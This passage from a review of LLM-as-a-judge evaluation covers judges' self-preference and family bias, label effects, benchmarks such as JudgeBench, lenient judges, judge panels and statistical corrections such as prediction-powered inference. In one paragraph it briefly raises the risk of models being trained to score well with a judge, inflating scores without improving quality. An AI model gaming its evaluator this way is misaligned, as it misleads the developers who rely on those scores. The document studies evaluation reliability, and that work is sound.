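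This design deals well with the objection that a strong model may deserve its own praise, because every judge ranks the same answer. Unlike Roytburg's control, however, it does not test how the same judge treats another model's equally weak answer. Models differ in their criteria for a good medical answer, and presumably write to those criteria. A judge that favours completeness will rank thorough answers highly, including its own, and the data do not show whether this preference is correct. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with physicians' judgments.

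Why a judge favours its own answers may matter little to someone comparing models. If it systematically ranks them three places higher than other judges do, its ranking is biased in its own favour whether the cause is recognition, familiarity or shared taste. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since hiding the author's name can't remove a preference for a style.

### Labels that name the author

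Ansari and colleagues tested whether names affect self-preference by showing the judges who wrote each answer on 200 of the questions. Average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges evidently didn't need the names to favour their own answers, so hiding names does not remove the bias.

Labels can still have an effect of their own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the task by having models select text rather than write it. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story ideas, such as events and characters. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Each model still had recognisable habits of selection. A simple program identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

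Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Much of this difference reflected the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher than others', but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points when they left out two judges that nearly always gave one of two neighbouring scores. With all ten judges it was 0.18 points, but a further analysis that allowed the effect to vary between judges found no significant self-preference.

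They then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, and which model had actually made it had no detectable effect. Six judges both raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

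The two studies probably disagree about labels because they used different ones. The label "Your own selection" directly identifies the work as the judge's own, whereas a list of model names does so only if the judge knows its own name. Names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. The judges in the medical study also ranked eight answers side by side, and labels may affect such a ranking less than they affect the rating of a single item.

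The effect of a label also depends on which quality the judge is asked to score. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. A developer who asks a model to criticise and improve "your previous answer" is using such a label, and could avoid the effect by presenting the text without saying who wrote it.

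### Relatives and students

A judge might also favour models that resemble it. Koyama and colleagues had 12 vision-language models caption 4,500 pictures and score all the captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the average score of each model's captions, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Some also favoured captions from related models. LLaVA-1.5, for example, rated captions from other LLaVA models highly. Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared components and overlapping training data are responsible.

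The medical study has two models from each of four companies, so it can show how judges treat close relatives. On average, the two judges from a family ranked that family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this includes each model's preference for itself. But combining the two published averages gives a rough idea of how much is left for the relative. Let *a* be the number of places by which a judge raises its own answer, compared with judges from other families, and *b* the number by which it raises its relative's. One of the seven outside judges in the earlier measure is the relative, so

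*a* − *b*/7 = 1.22 and (*a* + *b*)/2 = 1.27.

The solution is *a* = 1.39 and *b* = 1.16. Both are somewhat too high, because judges from other families rate these answers lower when they favour their own. Correcting for that gives about 1.1 and 0.8. Either way, a judge seems to favour its relative about four fifths as much as itself. This is an average over four families, which could differ widely.

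Roytburg and colleagues found less evidence of family preference in older models. Excluding the judge's relatives from the set of replacements barely changed the measured self-preference, which should have increased if judges treated relatives' wrong answers almost as leniently as their own. However, relatives may have supplied too few of the replacements to make a difference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which judges never score their own answers, so any favouritism must be towards other models in the family. The design also records the probability the judge assigns to the text of each answer, to test whether familiarity explains the preference.

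Training can create the same kind of relationship between models from different families. Developers often train a small model, the student, on a larger model's answers, and the student picks up some of the larger model's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined three kinds of judge: the same model that wrote the training text, a model developed from it and a model from the same family. All three kinds tended to favour the student. When Chen and colleagues trained two different models on the same data, each model's preference for its own answers weakened, probably because the two models' answers had become more alike.

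### A judge for its own smaller models

When a company uses its largest model to grade its smaller ones, the models are usually related, and the smaller ones have often been trained on the larger one's outputs. The evidence gives good reason to expect some favouritism, but the amount can't be assumed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down on general prompts, while Claude Sonnet 5 ranked its own answers up on medical ones. A correction measured for one judge and task may therefore shift scores in the wrong direction for another.

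Favouritism can distort the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, because a judge can give unearned credit only for wrong answers. Suppose a judge passes every correct answer, 10% of wrong answers from unrelated models and 15% of wrong answers from its own family. If a related and an unrelated model are each right 80% of the time, they score 83% and 82%. If each is right only 40% of the time, they score 49% and 46%, so the related model's false lead grows from one percentage point to three.

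The bias may partly cancel when both models being compared belong to the judge's family, which would help a developer choose between two versions of a small model. But if the new version was trained on more of the judge's answers, its score could rise because its answers sound more like the judge's, without any improvement in quality. The risk is greater if developers train models to score well with the judge.

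Changing the judging procedure can reduce self-preference somewhat. Asking the judge to reason before deciding had inconsistent effects in Roytburg's tests and sometimes raised self-preference in Yang's. Yang and colleagues had more success when the judge chose the better answer on each of five qualities and the majority decided the winner, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite all the answers in one style, the win-rate gap for the version of Llama 3.1 8B without chat training fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias without eliminating it.

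A developer can measure the remaining bias by adapting Roytburg's control. The test needs questions that both the small model and an unrelated model answered incorrectly, according to an answer key or an expert. If the judge passes more of the small model's wrong answers than the unrelated model's, it is favouring the related model. The developer should also compare how often the judge fails correct answers from each model, because the same bias could appear there.

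## Tests on answers that can be checked

When a question has a definite answer, a judge that accepts a wrong answer has made a mistake, even if many people agree with the judge. Researchers can count such mistakes using answer keys, software tests and programs that verify solutions, even when the answers are hard for people to assess by reading. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), for example, judges read a software issue and a proposed patch, then predict whether the patch resolves the issue. Researchers can compare these predictions with the results of the project's tests.

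An answer key usually covers only the final result, so a faulty argument that reaches the right number counts as correct. Similarly, a program can pass its tests and still contain a bug.

### One right answer and one wrong answer

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built pairs of answers that differ in correctness but not in style:

1. Take a hard question with a known answer, from a university-level exam, a set of logic puzzles, or a mathematics or programming contest.
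2. Have GPT-4o answer it several times.
3. Check every answer, and drop the question if the answers are all right or all wrong.
4. Pair a right answer with a wrong one.

One model wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge can't rely on a familiar style, and self-preference should not favour either answer. Of the 350 pairs, 154 test general knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

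GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% with one that told it to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues call this barely better than random guessing, but their scoring is stricter than that suggests. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders for only 25% of pairs. A judge with no knowledge could score 50% only by picking the same answer again after the two swapped places. GPT-4o therefore had some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, though not much.

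When Norman and colleagues ran JudgeBench in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the label on 96% of pairs. Its kappa was 0.88, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. In Tan and colleagues' tests, o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, scored 71% with little reasoning and 81% with a lot, so reasoning would probably have helped GPT-5.4 too.

These results show that a 2026 judge can grade a 2024 model's answers. They are weaker evidence that it can grade a 2026 model's answers, because the questions are ones that GPT-4o in particular got right only some of the time. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%, while GPT-4o scored 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 would probably score lower, too, on a set built from its own mistakes. The original questions have also been public for years,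 so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

### Grading what a judge cannot solve

Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench on the assumption that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. To test this, they had four models solve the questions as well as judge the pairs. These are the results for three of them:

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
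|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 57% | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 64% | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 47% | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% |

Overall, the four models judged answers about as well as they solved problems, but all four were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and better at writing programs than at judging them. An error in a written calculation is visible on the page, whereas finding a bug may require working out what a program does with unusual input. The similar overall scores also don't prove that a model misjudges answers to the same questions it fails to solve.

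*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence by comparing judges with experts on a set of business and finance questions. The set has 160 questions and 1,200 labelled answers, according to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026). Without a reference answer, the judges agreed with the experts mainly on questions that the judges could answer themselves.

A judge's overall agreement rate can hide its failure on questions it can't solve. Suppose a judge can solve 80 of 100 questions, grades 95% of those correctly, and guesses "right" or "wrong" at random on the other 20. It will grade 76 + 10 = 86 questions correctly on average, but its grades are useless on the 20 hardest questions, which are the ones most likely to distinguish between two strong models.

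A model that can solve a problem may still grade answers to it badly. In the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, wrong answers misled GPT-4 even on a problem it could solve by itself. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, it often repeated the mistake in the answers it was grading. A year later, *LiveBench* (2024) still found that GPT-4 Turbo made too many errors to judge competition mathematics and logic puzzles.

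Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested whether larger and newer judges can do without a reference. Five models received requests and a list of software tools, and planned which tools to use and in what order. Six judges, from a small open model to GPT-5.4, gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four qualities, such as choosing the right tools. A program scored the same qualities from 0 to 1 by comparing the plan with a verified solution. The alignment score is

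100 × (1 − the average distance between the judge's score and the program's).

Verma and colleagues report that all six judges, whatever their size, scored between 77% and 82% on hard requests when given no solution to consult. They describe this as a ceiling that a more capable judge can't exceed.

The ceiling is real in that a stronger judge gained very little. Averaged over the five planning models, the judges' alignment scores all fall between 78% and 80%. But alignment differs from accuracy, because a judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment score equal to the plans' own average score, and the prompt's default was full marks when a judge had no solution. The alignment scores therefore depend heavily on which model wrote the plans, ranging from 69–73% for the smallest planning model to 83–85% for Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the default to half marks raised the average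 by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest planning models and by at most 1 point for the others.

Verma and colleagues also made requests harder by wording them more vaguely while keeping the same solution. A vague request can have several sensible plans, so judges may have lost some of the missing 20 points because none of them had enough information to identify the intended plan.

### Who wrote the reference answer

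When a judge has a reference answer, the quality of the reference can matter more than the quality of the judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, agreed with people more often than GPT-4o did when Qwen had better references than the synthetic ones given to GPT-4o.

A judge's background knowledge can lower its agreement with human annotators. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had models check answers to factual questions against reference answers. On one set, GPT-4's kappa with human annotators was 0.63, while three smaller models scored between 0.73 and 0.75. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on its own knowledge instead of just comparing the two texts. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.73. The annotators had to decide only whether the answer contained the reference, so noticing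 an error in the reference would have lowered a judge's score.

In the planning tests, showing judges the verified solution helped two open models but lowered the alignment of GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. Verma and colleagues think that these two judges relied too heavily on the solution and marked down plans that did the same job in a different order. As a check, they replaced the solution with one from an unrelated task. On Llama 3.3 70B's plans for hard requests, Gemini scored 78.9% with either solution and 84.6% without one.

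They take this result as confirmation of their explanation, but it fits badly. If Gemini had relied on the solution to an unrelated task, it would have rejected nearly every plan, and its score would have dropped sharply. Having any reference in the prompt probably made Gemini stricter, and it probably made little use of the contents. The paper's main results also give Gemini 82.2% with the correct solution, so the two scores may not be exactly equal.

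The program that scored the plans applies a standard that somebody wrote. On 120 plans, it agreed with a human annotator on 93% of individual scores, but on only 82.5% of those for parameters, because it penalised harmless extra parameters that the annotator accepted. QwQ-32B was the judge closest to the program and GPT-OSS-120B was the closest to the annotator, so the choice of standard affected which judge came first, even for work that a program can check.

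### Leniency towards wrong answers

Judges can be much better at recognising correct answers than at catching wrong ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback, and each then judged the feedback from all 14. The judges recognised over 96% of correct feedback but caught less than 25% of incorrect feedback, according to *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary by AICET, the team's research centre at the National University of Singapore.

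Such a judge greatly inflates the score of a weak model. Suppose it passes 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones, and grades 100 answers from each of two models:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 50 |
| Correct answers passed | 86.4 | 48 |
| Wrong answers passed | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Score from the judge | 93.9% | 85.5% |

The weak model gains 35.5 points and the strong one 3.9, so a real gap of 40 points appears to be only 8.4. A developer might conclude that the weak model is nearly as good and choose it because it costs less.

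The judge grades 88.9% of the strong model's answers correctly but only 60.5% of the weak model's, so testing it only on the strong model would not reveal the problem.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge in the study. It caught 53.5% of incorrect feedback but recognised only 83.8% of correct feedback, the lowest share of any judge. In the example, it would show a gap of about 15 points, nearly twice the lenient judge's. A judge that wrongly fails more good answers can therefore still be better for comparing models.

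Human annotators supplied the labels in this study, because there are many valid ways to explain a bug. Self-preference can't explain much of the leniency, since only one in 14 of each judge's verdicts were about its own feedback.

Later judges can also be too generous. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), models marked students' mathematics, and no model matched the experts' mark on more than 38% of answers. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two marks on 29% of answers and GPT-5.2 on 41%. In the large disagreements, the models most commonly misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit where the experts gave none. But leniency depends on the task, since GPT-5 made few mistakes when Pombal and colleagues gave it specific software tests as criteria.

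### Panels of judges

Several judges together might catch errors that one misses. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Verga and colleagues tested a panel of three small models from different companies against GPT-4. The table gives each judge's kappa with human annotators on three sets of factual questions, all with reference answers.

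| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every set and cost seven to eight times less. But it was barely better than its best member on two sets and slightly worse than Haiku on the third, so most of its lead over GPT-4 came from the individual members. The panel more clearly improved fairness between models. On a harder set of questions, its errors in the models' accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, against 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. Verga and colleagues did not test panels on mathematics or reasoning, where the judges would have had little help in finding mistakes.

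Panels have done less well on such work. In the planning tests without a solution, a panel of all six judges scored 79.5% on GPT-5.4's plans for hard requests, about the same as the best single judge. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a small study of bias, found no clear case in which enlarging a panel made it more consistent than a single judge.

Majority voting can't fix a bias that most of the judges share. In the study of programming feedback, it only reduced the largest error in a model's score from 17.6% to 14.8%. A "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges flag it, reduced that error to 2.8%.

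A rough calculation shows why the veto works better. If each judge independently flags 25% of wrong answers, at least 4 of the 14 will flag a given wrong answer 48% of the time, but at least 8 will do so only 1% of the time. If each also wrongly flags 4% of correct answers, the veto will reject only about 0.2% of them. Real judges don't err independently, so these figures are only a guide. Choosing the threshold of 4 also requires labelled answers, and the best threshold could differ for another task.

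*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether a model is more likely to be right when it gives the same answer repeatedly. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course had models from the GPT-4.1 family answer hard questions 50 times each. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between how often a model gave its most common answer and whether that answer was right was positive but modest, between 0.20 and 0.59.

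GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on the science questions and had one of the weakest correlations. In 77% of cases, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so high agreement was only slight evidence that an answer was correct.

Agreement between models from different companies was not much safer to rely on. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions and counted how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option. The figures for agreement expected by chance account for each model's tendency to choose particular letters.

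| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The numbers are small, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions, and two models that both answered such a question correctly would appear to share a mistake. These models were answering questions, not judging answers. But if judges grade well mainly on questions they can answer, models that share a wrong answer will probably also accept it when they are used as judges on the same panel.

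### Judges trained on older models' answers

Developers often train a small model to judge because it costs less to run than a large general one. Its training examples come from the models that exist at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how such judges perform once stronger models are released.

The researchers built pairs of right and wrong answers in much the same way as JudgeBench. Four older or smaller models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems, supplied the weak answers. Five generally newer models, which solved 42% to 50%, supplied the strong ones. The researchers then trained judges using all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods.

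All nine judges trained on answers from weaker models were less accurate on pairs of answers from stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. When Singh and colleagues trained the judges on the stronger models' answers instead, all nine did better on those same pairs, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the choice of training answers explains at least part of the loss. The stronger models' pairs may also be harder to judge, because their wrong answers may contain subtler errors.

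Judges trained on strong answers still worked fairly well on the older models. Their accuracy on weak pairs ranged from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher than that of judges trained on weak answers. Developers can also train an existing judge further on new answers. Singh and colleagues tried one method for this, and it reduced the gap between strong and weak pairs from 5.5 points to 2.9 for one judge, from 3.2 to 0.8 for another and from 1.6 to 0.4 for the third.

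Unfamiliar questions often reduced a judge's accuracy more than unfamiliar models did. Singh and colleagues compared new answers to questions from the judge's training set with new answers to questions outside it. The judge was less accurate on the unfamiliar questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. If a developer introduces a harder test for a new model, the judge may therefore lose accuracy because both the questions and the model are unfamiliar, and the old measurements of its accuracy no longer apply.

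## What statistics allows: correcting a judge with a few trusted labels

If we know that a judge overrates a model by 4 points, we can subtract 4 points. But the error differs between models and tasks, so we have to measure it with trusted labels, the expense the judge was meant to avoid. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, its verdicts can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

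### The size and direction of the error

In their set-up, each answer has a true score *s*, which is 1 if the answer is good and 0 if it is bad, and the judge also gives it a 1 or a 0. Three numbers then describe the judge and the model together:

- *b* is the model's true rate, the share of its answers that are good.
- *p* is the share of good answers that the judge passes (its sensitivity).
- *q* is the share of bad answers that the judge fails (its specificity).

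The judge overrates the model whenever it passes a bad answer, which happens on a share (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) of all answers. It underrates the model whenever it fails a good one, on a share (1 − *p*)*b*. The difference is

mean judge error = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*.

A model with *b* = 0.8 gives 80 good answers out of 100. A judge with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.7 passes 72 of the good answers and 6 of the 20 bad ones. The model therefore scores 78% instead of 80%, so the mean judge error is −0.02, or −2 points. The judge is right about 72 good answers and 14 bad ones, an agreement rate of 86%.

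The error is small only because the 8 good answers the judge failed nearly cancel the 6 bad ones it passed. Another judge with 86% agreement could make all 14 mistakes in one direction and be off by 14 points. In general, an agreement rate of *r* lets the mean score be off by up to 1 − *r* in either direction, if the model has enough good or bad answers for the judge to get wrong. If the judge overrates one model by that much and underrates another by the same amount, it can reverse a true gap of almost 2(1 − *r*), or 28 points here. Dorner and colleagues point out that the best models often differ by only a few points, so agreement alone would have to exceed 99% for every model to guarantee their order.

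Errors can line up this badly when a model grades others against its own answers. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, a model scores a point only by repeating the mistake. A therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95 and B scores 80 + 5 = 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. Any set of models that are right wherever the judge is right will be ranked in exactly the reverse order, because a model loses a point for each question it gets right that the judge got wrong.

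The effect is weaker when questions have more than two options, because two wrong answers can then differ. Dorner and colleagues found that using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, badly scrambled the ranking of ten leading models but did not reverse it. A judge that reads an argument may also recognise an answer better than its own, so the reversal is a worst case.

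A judge with low agreement can still rank models well, however. Dorner and colleagues also tested an artificial judge that gave the right label 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. It ranked the models almost perfectly because its mistakes did not depend on which model it was grading.

### Adding a measured correction

Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge verdicts with a few trusted labels:

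estimate = judge's average score + average of (true score − judge's score) on the labelled answers.

Suppose the judge passes 78% of 10,000 answers. Experts label 100 of these answers, drawn at random, and pass 82, while the judge passes 79 of the same 100. The correction is +3 points, which raises the estimate from 78% to 81%. The estimate is right on average over many such samples, however biased the judge is.

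The method works even if nobody knows what the judge is biased towards. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated a comparison between two versions of a feedback tool, scored out of 25. The new version was 1.5 points better, but it wrote shorter text and the judge favored longer text, so the judge's scores put the new version 0.08 points behind. Correcting those scores with 15 trusted labels for each version, and no information about length, gave an estimated lead of 1.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

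However, a correction based on a few labels has a random error of its own. To see how much the judge helps, imagine that its verdicts are unlimited, so that we know its average score *μ* exactly. Let *j* be its score for an answer and *λ* a weight that we choose. The estimate is then the average over *n* labelled answers of

*s* − *λ*(*j* − *μ*).

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the method above. Because *j* − *μ* averages zero, any fixed weight gives the right answer on average. The variance is

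[Var(*s*) − 2*λ* Cov(*s*, *j*) + *λ*² Var(*j*)] / *n*,

which is smallest when *λ* = Cov(*s*, *j*)/Var(*j*). At that weight, it equals Var(*s*)(1 − *ρ*²)/*n*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's. Labels without a judge have a variance of Var(*s*)/*n*, so the judge makes each label worth

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores, no other unbiased method can do better unless it also models the individual questions.

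If *m* is the judge's average score, the squared correlation for yes-or-no verdicts is

*ρ*² = *b*(1 − *b*)(*p* + *q* − 1)² / [*m*(1 − *m*)].

In the worked case, this is 0.16 × 0.36 / (0.78 × 0.22) = 0.336, so each label is worth 1.5. A developer with 100 labels and unlimited verdicts from an 86% accurate judge gets the precision of about 150 labels alone. The best weight is 0.56, and with a weight of 1 each label would be worth only 1.15. If the judge gave verdicts on only 1,000 answers, the developer would get the precision of 143 labels instead of 150, by a formula that Arawjo gives for limited numbers of judge scores.

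A judge can often agree with an expert and still not reduce the number of expert labels needed. If the two each passed 90% of answers independently at random, they would agree 82% of the time and the judge's mean error would be zero. But their scores would be uncorrelated, so the judge's verdicts would save no labels.

### The twofold limit

Dorner and colleagues prove in their main theorem that if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true rate *b*, then *ρ*² is at most one half. The judge can therefore at most double the effective number of trusted labels, however many verdicts it supplies.

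The theorem assumes yes-or-no scores, labels drawn at random from the same pool as the verdicts, and no advance knowledge of the judge's error rates. It also compares the judge's success at grading with the model's success at answering. Dorner and colleagues accept that this comparison is a sensible test of which is more capable only if grading and answering are about equally hard.

They prove it by searching for the largest possible correlation, but a shorter argument also works. A grader that passed every answer would be right on a share *b* of them. Compared with that grader, the judge gains a correct verdict each time it rejects a bad answer and loses one each time it rejects a good answer. If the judge is no more accurate overall, it must reject at least as many good answers as bad ones, so at most half of the answers it rejects are bad.

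Call that share *a*, and suppose that bad answers are more common among those the judge rejects than among those it passes. Within the rejected group, the verdict leaves a variance of *a*(1 − *a*) in the true scores unexplained. The variance that the verdicts explain is at most *a*² per rejected answer. Since *a* is at most one half, *a*² is no larger than *a*(1 − *a*). The verdicts therefore explain no more variance than they leave unexplained, so *ρ*², the explained share, is at most one half.

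The table applies the formulas to two judges, each grading a weaker and a stronger model.

| Judge | Model's true rate | Agreement | Mean judge error | Worth of one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.7 | 80% | 86% | −2.0 points | 1.5 |
| *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.7 | 90% | 88% | −6.0 points | 1.3 |
| *p* = *q* = 0.98 | 80% | 98% | −1.2 points | 8.5 |
| *p* = *q* = 0.98 | 98% | 98% | −1.9 points | 1.9 |

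The theorem does not cover the worked case, because the judge's 86% is above the model's 80%, but the saving is still well below twofold. A judge has to be much more accurate than the model before it saves many labels. In a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/*ε*. Cutting the labels to a tenth therefore requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model, and even that may not be enough.

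With a judge that agrees with the trusted labels 98% of the time, each trusted label is worth 8.5 labels used without the judge if the model being tested is right 80% of the time. If the model is as accurate as the judge, each label is worth only 1.9, because half of the few answers the judge rejects are then correct. Developers face this second case when they test a new model that may surpass every available judge.

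The limit can be much lower. When the judge uses its own answers to grade yes-or-no classifiers that are strictly better than it is, as in the example of models A and B, each label is worth at most 1.125.

### Savings on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the correlations on real data. On MMLU, where the judge's own answers served as the answer key, a label was worth less than two except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where they compared GPT-4's verdicts with the majority of the experts, the figure came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

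Letting the judge express doubt helped somewhat. Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer instead of a plain yes or no. The worth of a label rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects also rarely raised the worth above two. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the worth exceeded two in six subjects.

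Judges have become much stronger since then, and the limit does not apply when they grade old or small models. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 when it judged pairs of GPT-4o's answers. If its correlation with the labels was also about 0.88, each trusted label would be worth about four labels used without the judge.

The savings in labels were more modest in a 2026 test. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library tested on R-Judge, a set of AI agents' records with safety labels. The judge was off by about 13 points, and the corrected 90% intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than those from labels alone. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so getting equally narrow intervals from labels alone would take about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many labels.

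In simulations with up to 1,000 judge scores, Arawjo found that a label combined with those scores was worth about 1.5 labels alone at a squared correlation of 0.4 (a kappa near 0.6), and about 2.3 at a squared correlation of 0.6. Arawjo recommends not using the judge when the squared correlation is below 0.2.

Arawjo also simulated researchers who skip the correction and run significance tests on the judge's raw scores. With numerical scores, false findings were most common when the judge and the human raters agreed almost perfectly, probably because a small, steady bias is more likely to produce a significant result when the scores contain little noise. Even with yes-or-no verdicts and a kappa of 0.81, a biased judge produced false findings about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

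### Correcting from known error rates

If we already know the judge's error rates, there is a simpler correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Solving the equation for the judge's expected score, *m* = *pb* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*), for *b* gives

*b* = (*m* + *q* − 1) / (*p* + *q* − 1).

In the worked case, this is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.48/0.6 = 0.8, the true rate.

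In practice, *p* and *q* have to be estimated from labelled answers, and the formula uses those labels inefficiently. With 200 labels drawn at random from the model's own answers and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of about 4.0 points, compared with 2.8 for the labels alone and 2.3 for prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even unweighted prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen when samples are large.

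*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an example in which about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. The example uses the same judge as the worked case, but the model's raw score is 30%, which for this judge means that none of the model's answers are good. For a model with a true rate of 80%, the same method would need roughly 560 labels, split evenly between good and bad answers. Without a judge, about 250 ordinary labels would give an equally narrow interval.

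The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the labelled answers need not come from the model being tested. Suppose a developer labelled an old model's answers and found that half were good, but that the judge's score was 10 points too high. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 10 points from the new model's 78%, giving 68%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 80%, as long as *p* and *q* are the same for both models.

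The judge's error rates often differ between models. If the judge is more lenient towards the new model and fails only 50% of its bad answers, the raw score is 82%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives (0.82 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 86.7%. The leniency added 4 points to the raw score, and the correction increased this to 6.7 points because it divides by *p* + *q* − 1. That number is smaller for a worse judge, so the correction exaggerates any difference in how the judge treats the two models even more.

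*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a real example from the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two judges compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, and both were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

| Gemma's lead in biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
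| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

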